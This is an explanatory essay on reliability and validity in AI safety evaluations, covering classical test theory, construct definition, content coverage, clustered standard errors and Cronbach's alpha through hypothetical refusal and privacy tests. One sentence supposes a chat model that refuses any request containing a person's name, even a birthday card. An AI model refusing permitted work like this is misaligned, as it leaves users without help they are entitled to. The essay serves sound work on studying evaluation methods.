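# Consistency across test sets and validity in AI safety evaluation

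## Reliability, validity and the parts of a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation gives an AI model prompts or tasks and scores its responses for a property relevant to safety, such as refusing harmful requests or not flattering the user. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and regulators, customers and outside researchers rely on the scores. A score from one batch of prompts could be a fluke, so evaluators often repeat the test with a second batch and take a similar score as a sign that the test works.

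Psychometrics, the study of mental tests, distinguishes reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a Stanford textbook that applies psychometrics to AI benchmarks, illustrates the difference with a bathroom scale that is reliable but not valid because it reads 70 kg whoever steps on it.

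### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a team wants to know whether a chat model refuses to help with crime. The construct is the property the team wants to measure, in this case the model's tendency to refuse requests when fulfilling them would help someone do serious harm. The team can't observe this tendency directly, so it needs a method for inferring it from the model's replies.

The team starts by asking another language model to write thirty requests in each of ten categories of crime, then deletes near-duplicates and asks for replacements. That model, its instructions and the deletion rule together form the generator, and the resulting 300 requests are the test set. The chat model answers each request, and a judge scores the answers. The judge consists of a third language model, a rubric (a reply counts as a refusal if it withholds the help requested) and a threshold that determines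 which of the model's scores, between 0 and 1, count as refusals. An aggregation rule turns the 300 verdicts into one figure. If the rule is the share of refusals and the judge finds 282 of them, the score is 94 per cent. The final part is the decision, which is to release the chat model if it scores at least 90 per cent.

Truong and Koyejo point out that every AI evaluation produces a table with a row for each system and a column for each item. The aggregation rule reduces a row to a single number, which can lose a lot of information. The 282 refusals might consist of 263 out of 270 in nine of the categories and 19 out of 30 in the tenth. A team that reports the score for its worst category would publish 63 per cent from the same replies, and would not release the model.

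The other parts involve similar choices. The team could have collected requests from a moderation team's logs, or paid people to judge the replies. In psychometrics, a facet is any feature of a measurement that could have been different, and each facet can affect the score.

### Observed score, true score and error

Run the whole procedure again and the 94 may come back as 92 or 95. Classical test theory, which grew up around examinations and intelligence tests, deals with this by splitting an observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

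X = T + E

A model's true score is the average it would get over an endless series of repetitions. The error is whatever separates one observed score from that average. It follows that errors average out to zero and do not correlate with true scores, so that across a group of models the variances add up: var(X) = var(T) + var(E). Reliability is the true scores' share of the total:

reliability = var(T) / var(X)

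In a hypothetical set of thirty models, refusal scores have a variance of 100, which is a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If true scores account for 81 of that variance and error for 19, reliability is 0.81, and a model's score will typically be about 4.4 points (the square root of 19) from its true score.

Reliability in this sense depends on the group as well as the test. If thirty models that all refuse nearly everything take the same test, and their true scores have a variance of only 4, reliability drops to 4/23, or about 0.17, although the error is no larger than before. Reliability is undefined for the bathroom scale that always reads 70 kg, because its readings have no variance. A team that tests a single model three times and gets similar scores has learned something about the size of the error but has not yet estimated reliability.

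The name "true score" has long misled students. Borsboom (2017), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, traces the confusion to astronomy. Astronomers measured a planet's position many times and took the average as an estimate of its real position. They assumed that weather and other accidents pushed their readings equally in all directions, which could be false if, for instance, the telescope was bent. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, whose 1968 textbook gave classical test theory its standard form, instead defined the true score as the expected observed score. Errors then average to zero by definition, even if the telescope is bent.

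Lord and Novick also had to explain what repetition could mean for people, who remember their answers and get tired. They borrowed a thought experiment in which a tester repeatedly asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations and resets his mind after each answer. Language models are close to this case, because each conversation starts from the same state unless the developer has given the model a memory. An evaluator can therefore ask the same question a thousand times. This makes the true score easier to estimate, but it doesn't make that score a better measure of the construct.

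In one of Borsboom's examples, a diagnostic test detects Alzheimer's disease in 80 per cent of the patients who have it. If the disease is coded as 1 and its absence as 0, a patient with the disease has a value of 1 on the construct but a true score of 0.80 on the test, because the true score is the patient's average result over repeated tests. Another example is a deliberately silly test that adds up answers to a question about wanting to be a military leader, a piece of arithmetic and a question about being over six feet tall, then multiplies the total by the number of letters in the person's name. Each person would get much the same result each time, and results would differ widely between people, so the test would probably be highly reliable even though it measures nothing anyone cares about.

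Let C be the score a model would get if the safety evaluation captured the construct perfectly, and B the procedure's constant bias for that model. Then T = C + B. Averaging over a thousand repetitions removes the random error E but leaves B unchanged. Suppose the judge counts every reply that opens with an apology as a refusal, even if the reply then helps. If all models gain five points this way, their ranking stays the same, but some pass the 90 per cent threshold when they should not. If only some models tend to apologise, the bias differs between models and becomes part of var(T), where it can raise reliability. Truong and Koyejo describe the same effect in multiple-choice benchmarks, where a model's preference for a certain answer position is perfectly consistent and does not average out as items are added.

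### Why reliability limits validity without supplying it

Unreliable scores cannot track anything closely, and classical test theory gives this a precise form. Let Y be some outside criterion, say how often each of the thirty models turns malicious users away after release. If the errors in the test have nothing to do with Y, then whatever X shares with Y it shares through T, and

corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √reliability

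A score's correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, because no correlation exceeds 1. If the reliability is 0.81, the correlation can be at most 0.90.

Reliability puts a ceiling on the correlation between test and criterion but does not guarantee a high one. The other factor, corr(T, Y), can take any value from −1 to 1 whatever the reliability. The team can add items of the same kind until reliability approaches 1, and the correlation with real-world refusals may still be zero, because the added items repeat whatever was wrong with the old ones. The formula also assumes that the test's errors are uncorrelated with the criterion. If the same erratic judge scores both the test replies and the replies to real users, and makes the same mistakes on both, the shared error can push the correlation above the ceiling even if neither measure is any good.

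Very high consistency can count against a test. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a benchmark made of a thousand copies of one easy question, which would have very high internal consistency but almost no validity. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, which set out the idea for psychologists, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote that high internal consistency may lower validity, and that correlations between items support a test only if the theory of the trait predicts them. If an AI safety team drops its fraud items because models behave differently on them than on the weapons items, the remaining items will be more consistent but will measure a narrower property. Cronbach and Meehl thought the theory also determines whether stable scores over time support a test.

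### Four ways to repeat a test

The true score is an average over repetitions, but this definition doesn't specify what counts as a repetition. Borsboom asks what varies from one repetition to the next. If nothing varies, the source of the error is unexplained. If everything may vary, even a person's wish to look good becomes random error, though testers treat it as a textbook example of a systematic influence. So some things must vary while others stay fixed, and someone has to choose which. In AI evaluation there are four common choices.

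| Repetition | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same items | Chance in the model's replies and the judge's verdicts | The items, the generator, the judge's rubric |
| Resampling from a pool | Also which items the evaluator draws | The pool and the generator behind it, the rubric |
| Regenerating by the same recipe | Also the wording and content of every item | The generator, the rubric, the answer format |
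| Building a new test by a different recipe | Also the generator, and often the judge and the format | The construct, if the evaluator manages to hold it fixed |

Rerunning the same test is the easiest check and the least informative. With the model's temperature (which controls randomness in its replies) set to zero, a rerun may reproduce the first score exactly, in which case the agreement shows little more than that the computer works correctly. Resampling the requests introduces sampling error, which is easy to calculate. If a model refuses 94 per cent of the requests in a large pool, its refusal rate on a random sample of 300 will typically differ from that figure by about 1.4 percentage points.

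Regenerating the requests gives the chat model 300 that it has never seen, but the same generator writes them. If the generator tends to phrase criminal requests bluntly, using words like "untraceable" and "illegal", and the chat model reacts to those words, then the new requests will draw the same refusals as the old 300. Under a different recipe, specialists would rewrite requests from moderation logs, where people who want help with a crime seldom say so, and human readers would judge the replies.

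What counts as error depends on the kind of repetition the team chooses. If the team only reruns, resamples or regenerates, the effect of the generator's blunt vocabulary is part of the true score, and agreement between results cannot reveal it. When the team averages over recipes, the vocabulary is one of several influences that vary, and its effect becomes part of the error, which statisticians can divide into variance components, one for each facet. A claim that a test is reliable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of repetition.

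When a new recipe gives a different answer, 71 per cent instead of 94, the disagreement does not show which test is at fault. Cronbach and Meehl observed that when two tests ought to correlate but do not, the problem may lie in either test or in how the tester has formulated the construct.

### Four accounts of validity

Psychometricians agree on most of the mathematics above but disagree about what validity is, and this disagreement affects what an evaluator has to show.

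Cronbach and Meehl wrote for testers who have no criterion they fully trust, which is the usual position in safety evaluation. They define a construct as a postulated attribute that shows itself in test performance. It gets its meaning from a nomological network, a system of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things one can observe. Testers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them. In one example, test scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Scores also correlate 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The multitrait-multimethod matrix, invented later, arranges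 such expected and unexpected correlations in a table. Validity is always a matter of degree. In another of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge and 0.60 with an imperfect laboratory measure of creativity. Squaring these figures puts the share of variance due to creativity between 36 and 84 per cent.

In 1989 Samuel Messick broadened validity to mean a single overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the inferences and the actions that people base on test scores. Borsboom quotes this definition in order to reject it. Under Messick's definition, the consequences of testing are relevant evidence. Truong and Koyejo apply this view to a case in which regulators adopt a safety benchmark for compliance, developers then optimise for its items, and people keep citing the higher scores as proof of safety although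 real risks remain.

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) breaks this broad judgement into steps. The evaluator writes down each inference that leads from the responses to the intended use, then examines the weak ones. More ambitious claims need more support. For the refusal test, the inferences would be roughly that the judge marked the replies correctly, that the 300 requests represent others of their kind, that refusing such requests in a test carries over to refusing real users, and that, given all this, 90 per cent is a sensible threshold for release. Fresh items from the same generator support only the inference from these 300 requests to others like them.

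Borsboom thinks the whole tradition is mistaken. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets two conditions for a test to be valid for measuring an attribute: the attribute must exist, and variations in it must cause variations in the test results. Whether a test meets these conditions doesn't depend on what evidence anyone has collected. Gathering that evidence is validation, which is separate from validity. On this definition, validity has no degrees. Borsboom also notes that the square root of reliability is not an upper limit on validity, because validity is not a correlation. The square root of reliability still limits how well scores can predict, and the dispute is over whether prediction should be called validity.

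He objects to the nomological network because psychology has never had one dense enough to single out one construct. If intelligence is whatever is associated with more general knowledge and less crime, too many things qualify. Theories of what happens inside language models are even newer than psychological theories, so the objection applies at least as strongly to safety evaluation.

Suppose researchers found that a chat model's refusals of weapons requests and of fraud requests depend on unrelated mechanisms. The model would then have no single tendency to refuse, so by Borsboom's standard a test meant to measure one would be invalid, however useful its total score. Cronbach and Meehl allow a construct to be little more than a summary of behaviours that occur together, so they could keep the score as long as its predictions held up. Kane would ask how the team intends to use the score.

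Researchers disagree about what validity is a property of. For Messick and Kane, it belongs to an interpretation or use of scores, so one test can support one claim and fail to support another. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2017) apply it to the test itself, so that an IQ test is valid for intelligence if the sentence "IQ-scores measure intelligence" is true. They concede, to their own surprise, that the truth of that sentence depends on which theory of measurement one adopts, and that neither logic nor data forces the choice, so norms and values play a part, much as Messick had said. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek (2015) objects that the word has been used for two incompatible things, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it. The refusal test shows why one might want to separate them. It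 could measure refusal very well, and a pass mark of 90 per cent could still be reckless for a model that fails mostly on requests about weapons. Truong and Koyejo adopt Borsboom's causal definition but a few pages later call validity a property of the inference and not of the instrument, the position that Borsboom and his co-authors argue against.

An evaluator with a release date cannot wait for this debate to be resolved, but can use ideas from both sides. For practical purposes, validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct for a stated use. This definition is close to those of Messick and Kane. Borsboom contributes the most useful question about a score of 94 per cent, which is what caused it. The chat model may have withheld help because the requests were harmful, it may have reacted to the word "untraceable", or the judge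 may have reacted to the word "sorry". A second batch of requests from the same generator, scored by the same judge, will produce about the same figure in all three cases.

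## Stating the property and the claim before comparing test sets

Suppose a team wants to know whether its chat model protects people's privacy. The model scores 97 per cent on the first 400 prompts and 96 per cent on 400 new ones produced by the same method. The second score is good evidence for a claim about prompts of this kind, but weak evidence that the public can trust the model with personal data. The team should therefore write down its claim before running the second batch. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever claim the two scores seem to support.

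### From a broad idea to a number

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a scheme from political science that divides measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition chosen from that range. Measurement instruments are the procedures and materials used to produce numbers, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules, and the measurements are those numbers.

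As a background concept, privacy protection is broad. It might mean not reciting personal details from the training data, not helping a stalker find an address, not passing one user's messages to another, or not guessing a user's illness from hints. People also disagree about particular cases, such as whether repeating an address already on a public website does any harm.

The team settles on the first meaning. Its systematized concept is that the model protects privacy to the extent that it does not disclose a private individual's home address, phone number or email address from its training data when a user asks. At this level, Wallach and colleagues also want the team to explain how the concept relates to observable things, whether it causes them or is defined by them. The team must then choose indicators, the variables it will record, and a way to combine them. It uses three indicators,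 one for each kind of detail, and each is 1 if a reply discloses that detail. A reply counts as a leak if any indicator is 1, and the score is the share of replies without a leak.

The team builds its instrument only at this stage. It consists of prompts about people whose details the team has found in the training data, a program that searches the replies for those details, and a rule for near matches. Wallach and colleagues list the choices that come up in testing for regurgitation, the verbatim or near-verbatim repetition of training data. Testers have to decide whether 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) count as a piece of training data or whether it takes 50, whether a translation counts, which attacks to consider, and what they can do if they have no access to the training data. Each choice changes what the score means. The team takes the measurement last and finds that 388 of the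 400 replies (97 per cent) contain no leak.

The figure also depends on where the prompts come from. Wallach and colleagues ask evaluators to specify a population, such as typical use or adversarial use, and a design for sampling from it. Few ordinary conversations contain an attempt to extract someone's address, so the team would learn little from a random sample of them about how the model responds to a determined stalker. An unreleased model has no user conversations to sample. Replaying messages that users sent to an older model is a poor substitute, because what users type depends on that model's previous reply. The team could simulate users, but would then have to check that the simulated users behave like real ones.

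Researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues' examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping that give only high-level definitions of a stereotype. The crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding, and they could disagree about whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype.

A comparison between test sets is hard to interpret without an explicit definition of the property each one measures. If two sets share a definition but give different results, the likely cause is the prompts, the scoring or the sampling. If their definitions differ, the results may differ simply because the sets measure different things. Similar results can also be a coincidence. A model might score 97 per cent on both withholding memorised addresses and refusing to track down strangers, but neither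 result would confirm the other.

### How far the claim reaches

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim and works out what evidence it needs. It distinguishes claims about a criterion that an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook, from claims about a construct that nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning. Like Kane, the paper calls for more evidence the further a claim goes beyond what the evaluator measured.

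Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The narrowest claim is that a model answers such questions accurately. The questions must then cover the three subjects properly, and the result must hold in any other settings the claim covers. A broader claim is that the model is good at answering scientific questions in general. This is still a criterion, but a different one from what GPQA measures, so the claim needs evidence that GPQA scores predict it, for example from a comparison with results on real graduate exams. The broadest claim is that the model can reason. It requires evidence that GPQA captures the components of reasoning, that its scores agree with other tests of reasoning, and that they don't merely reflect memorised facts. Based on the paper that introduced GPQA, Salaudeen and colleagues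 judge most of this evidence to be missing or incomplete.

It is easy to overlook a step from one criterion to another because the two can sound similar. In biosecurity, for example, Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help a user troubleshoot a failed experiment. Similarly, a model's answers to a questionnaire about its own conduct are not the same thing as its behaviour as an agent.

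The privacy team could make any of four claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a regenerated batch adds |
|---|---|---|
| The model passed 388 of these 400 items | Accurate scoring | Nothing |
| It would pass about 97 per cent of similar items | Also a definition of "similar", items that cover it, and a margin of error | A direct check, for items from the same recipe |
| It has a tendency to protect personal details | Also agreement with other measures of the tendency, and evidence against rival explanations | Very little |
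| It is safe to deploy | Also how often people will ask, how much harm a leak does, and a defensible pass mark | Very little |

There are at least two alternatives to the third claim. The model may have had nothing to withhold because it had not memorised the details. Or it may refuse any request that contains a person's name, even one to write a birthday card.

The fourth claim depends on facts that no set of prompts contains. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) built a trial benchmark of how models respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that result in injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the threshold for a good reply 12.5 per cent of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly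 because the researchers put its platform share at 59 per cent and Anthropic's at 3 per cent. The estimate rests on assumptions about usage and does not count actual injuries, but it shows how two models with the same score could cause very different amounts of harm once deployed.

Wallach and colleagues begin with a concept and ask how to measure it well. Salaudeen and colleagues also allow an evaluator to start with an existing, imperfect test and work out which claims it can support. They draw on the psychometricians Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who argued that a test can be valid for a practical use even if nobody agrees on what it measures. If privacy scores reliably predicted how many leaks users reported after release, a regulator could use them without settling what privacy is. But someone would have to collect those reports first, and safety teams usually have to decide before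 release.

For such decisions, Salaudeen and colleagues advise deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable, recording where the evidence is weak, and requiring more evidence where errors could do more harm. They also recommend including outside auditors in the review and publishing a record of the decision and the reasons for it.

### Omissions that every new batch repeats

A regenerated batch looks most convincing as evidence for the second claim in the table, which concerns "similar" items, but it supports that claim only if the recipe covers everything the team means by "similar". Psychometricians call this content coverage.

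Suppose that every prompt in the privacy test asks for a named person's details in a single English message. The test includes no simulated users who piece the information together over ten messages, supply half a phone number and ask for the rest, or pretend to be the person's doctor. Suppose also that these approaches make up a fifth of the requests that the team's definition covers, and that the model withholds the details in only half of them. Its overall rate is then 0.8 × 97 + 0.2 × 50, or about 88 per cent, but it will still score near 97 per cent on each new batch from the recipe.

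A test set can also have omissions even when its items come from a trusted source. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles large numbers, a weakness of language models.

The usual remedy is to draw up a content map before anyone writes prompts. For the privacy test, this could be a grid with kinds of personal detail along one side, ways of asking along the other, and the number of prompts in each cell. Someone other than the recipe's author should then look for missing rows. Wallach and colleagues' running example is a test for text that demeans social groups. Members of those groups might notice that the list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".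 Comparing scores between batches would not reveal that omission. If the team can't fill an empty cell, it can still narrow the claim to single messages in English.

### One cause or many parts

Low agreement is harder to interpret than it looks, because constructs come in two kinds. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, set out both. In a reflective model, the construct causes the scores on its indicators:

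xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the construct, αᵢ is the indicator's baseline, λᵢ is its loading, or how strongly it responds to the construct, and εᵢ is noise. If the noise in two indicators is unrelated, their covariance is λ₁λ₂ var(ξ). Indicators with substantial loadings must therefore correlate if the models tested differ on the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI benchmarks, which should share a signal beyond their separate errors if they measure the same construct.

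In a formative model the arrow points the other way, and the parts make up the construct:

η = γ₁y₁ + γ₂y₂ + … + δ

The weights γ set how much each part counts, and δ stands for anything the listed parts leave out. A fixed index has no δ. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* uses the standard example of socio-economic status, which combines occupation, education, residence and income. A person's income can rise while their education stays the same, and the parts may correlate positively, negatively or not at all. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* explains that internal consistency therefore does not test the validity of such a measure. Content coverage matters more, as does how much the result changes when one part is missing.

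Suppose the privacy team believes that a single disposition makes its model protective, but models' scores on address prompts are unrelated to their scores on phone-number prompts. The items may be too noisy, or there may be no such disposition. If the team instead defines privacy protection as a composite of withholding memorised details and refusing to locate strangers, scores on these two parts need not correlate across models, since one may depend on how the developer cleaned the training data and the other on how it trained the model to refuse. Scores on two batches of prompts about memorised details should still correlate.

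A composite score also depends on the proportion of each kind of prompt in the test. A model might leak on 2 per cent of memorisation prompts and help with 20 per cent of requests to locate strangers. Its failure rate would be 11 per cent on an even mix, but 5.6 per cent on a test in which four out of five prompts concern memorisation. Test designers often set these proportions by accident. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a well-known general-knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average favours models that are good at law.

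Data can help decide which model fits. Sühr and colleagues examined a personality questionnaire item about being inventive, which is meant to reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36 per cent of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6 per cent. This is a reason not to assume that items that belong together in people also do so in a language model. The result is weaker evidence about differences between models, because all the variation came from one model answering the same questions repeatedly. The researchers themselves say that treating a model as a population is disputable.

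Before it sees the scores, the team should say whether it considers the property a single trait or a composite. If it waits, it can take high correlations as proof of a single trait and explain away low ones by calling the property a composite.

### How benchmark papers define what they measure

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often researchers take these steps. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, three covered from 2018 to 2024 and three from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The reviewers coded what each article set out to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its claims. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on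 a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate.

About 22 per cent of the articles did not define the phenomenon they measured. The reviewers considered 48 per cent of the definitions that were given contested, and named harmlessness as a typical example from alignment research. Some 61 per cent of the articles described the phenomenon as a composite. Convenience samples, meaning readily available datasets, supplied all the items in 12 per cent of the benchmarks and some of the items in another 27 per cent. Only 16 per cent of the articles reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it can't show whether developers' own safety tests are better or worse.

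Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, build a representative set of items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination (test items appearing in training data), use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's construct validity. Error analysis can take little time, as for the privacy team, which has only 12 leaks to read. If most of them are company switchboard numbers, the program has been counting something outside the team's definition.

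A further difficulty with safety benchmarks is that "safety" is not one property. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that only 38 per cent grounded their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard, and just 34 per cent specified the risks they left out. A pass or fail rate was the main or only result in 79 per cent, and only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity. About 68 per cent relied on single-turn exchanges. The researchers describe their counts as indicative trends.

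Yu and colleagues also criticise the 81 per cent of benchmarks that test only known, predefined risks. This limitation is a serious flaw if a developer cites the result as evidence of safety in general, but not if the benchmark is presented only as a test of those risks. Broad labels can also hide differences. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, combines very different kinds of harm into a single attack success rate, whether or not one underlying tendency governs them all. Yu and colleagues cite other research which found that prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into separate clusters, such as planning an attack and role-playing in a story.

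Evaluators also run the tests differently. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies and found that evaluators had not applied any single protocol covering several dimensions of safety consistently across the leading models. Organisations assume different attackers, use different judges and allow different numbers of attempts. Two developers could both report that their models resist 97 per cent of attacks even if one allowed a single attempt per request and the other allowed a hundred.

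## Measuring how far test sets agree

The privacy team's chat model withheld personal details in 388 of 400 replies (97 per cent) to the first batch of prompts and in 384 of 400 (96 per cent) to the second. To judge whether these figures agree, the team needs to know how much they would differ by chance, and whether it cares about only these prompts, other prompts from the same generator, or prompts from anyone. Each of the usual statistics covers only some of these cases.

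### Standard errors and the bootstrap

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an imaginary, unlimited supply of similar questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the observed score and the score on that whole supply. For a pass rate p on n independent items, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives 0.85 percentage points for the first batch and 0.98 for the second. The standard error of the difference is √(0.85² + 0.98²), or 1.3 points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5 points. The results are compatible with identical leak rates, but also with the second kind of prompt causing twice as many leaks as the first. If a difference of two points would matter to the team, 400 prompts per batch are too few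 to rule it out.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, and generated items often aren't. The 400 prompts may, for example, come from 40 templates with ten names put into each. A model that gives in to a template with one name will probably give in to it with others. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision with the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. With ten items per template and a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the score is 3.7 times what the simple formula gives. The standard error rises from 0.85 to 1.6 points, and the 400 prompts carry about as much information as 108 independent ones.

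Clustered standard errors estimate this inflation from the data by adding up how far items in the same cluster deviate from the average together. When Miller computed them for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it hardly changed. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. The privacy team's 40 templates are below that minimum.

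Reusing the templates also makes the batches agree more closely than independent ones would. If the second batch puts new names into the same 40 templates, any peculiarity of a template affects both scores equally and cancels out of the difference. Each score is still uncertain by 1.6 points as an estimate for other templates.

Safety scores are often close to 100 per cent, where the simple formula for the standard error is unreliable. For a model that leaks nothing in 60 replies, it gives a standard error of zero, which would mean the true rate is known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tens of thousands of small test sets with known true rates. With 100 items, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. Clustered standard errors did not solve the problem in small samples. For a simple pass rate, the researchers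 recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For 60 successes out of 60, the Wilson interval is 94 to 100 per cent.

A bootstrap estimates the interval by simulation instead of a formula. The evaluator draws 400 items at random from the original 400, returning each one before drawing the next, computes the score, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average, but it is useful for scores without a convenient formula, such as a model's rate in its worst category. When items share templates, the evaluator should resample whole clusters, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are also too narrow for small test sets. Bootstrap samples all reuse the same 400 prompts, so agreement among them is not agreement between separate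 test sets.

Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from chance in the replies. Asking each question many times shrinks only the second part. In one of Miller's examples, with questions spread evenly from impossible to trivial, unlimited repetition removes two thirds of the variance, and only more questions can reduce the rest. Setting the temperature to zero is not a substitute for repeated runs, because it changes the behaviour under test and, in another of Miller's examples, triples the variance between questions.

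Near-perfect agreement between runs can also result from a technical fault. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked language-model judges to score the same answers three times. At first, the results were identical in 99.8 per cent of cases because the service that relayed the requests had stored the first reply and was returning it again.

### A fixed benchmark and a wider population

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes two quantities that a single percentage can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. The privacy team's 97 per cent estimates both, but with different margins of error. If the team cares only about these 400 prompts,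 the only uncertainty comes from chance in the replies, and the simple formula gives an interval that is too wide. If the team wants to know how the model performs on similar prompts, the choice of prompts adds uncertainty as well.

The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change a conclusion. In NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Likewise, two test sets drawn from the same population can have truly different benchmark accuracies because one happens to contain harder items.

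Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. These regressions give narrower uncertainty intervals than plain averages if their assumptions hold, and they show where the variation comes from. The AI models scored about 83 per cent on average on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the tables task, their results varied less when a question was repeated but more from one question to another. An evaluator would therefore gain more from adding questions to the tables task and from repeating questions on the fallacies task.

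The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) takes a similar approach with HiBayES, a Bayesian framework for data in which repetitions are nested within questions, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. The institute says current practice often overlooks this structure.

Both approaches improve on a bare percentage, but if one generator wrote all 400 prompts, even a correct interval for generalized accuracy applies only to other prompts from that generator. Official guidance gives evaluators limited help in going further. NIST writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI bodies, does not cover automated refusal tests, or how to build evaluations and interpret their results.

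### Split-half correlation and Cronbach's alpha

A standard error describes the score of one model. Reliability, the true scores' share of the variance between models, takes scores from a group of models. The simplest way to estimate it is to divide the items at random into two halves, score every model on each half and correlate the two columns of scores. Because each half is shorter than the whole test, the evaluator then applies the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a test K times as long:

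r_K = Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

If the halves correlate 0.70, the estimate for the full test is 1.40/1.70, or 0.82.

A different split would give a slightly different answer. Cronbach's alpha is in effect the average over all possible splits. For k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of total scores)

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is zero. The more the item scores rise and fall together across models, the closer alpha gets to 1. When all items have the same variance and the average correlation between them is r, the formula simplifies to α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

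Near-duplicate items inflate alpha because the formula counts every correlation between items as a sign of the common property, even when the correlation comes from shared wording. For example, a refusal test of 20 scenarios with an average correlation of 0.10 has an alpha of 0.69. Suppose the team adds four paraphrases of each scenario, written by a language model, for a total of 100 items. Versions of the same scenario correlate 0.90, and all other pairs still correlate 0.10. The average correlation rises only to 0.13, but with 100 items alpha rises to 0.94. If the team instead averages the five versions of each scenario and computes alpha from the 20 averages, it gets 0.71. Averaging removes a little of the noise due to wording, which raises alpha by about 0.02, but the test still covers only 20 scenarios.

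A random split has the same flaw because it puts versions of one scenario in both halves. Keeping all versions of a scenario in the same half fixes this.

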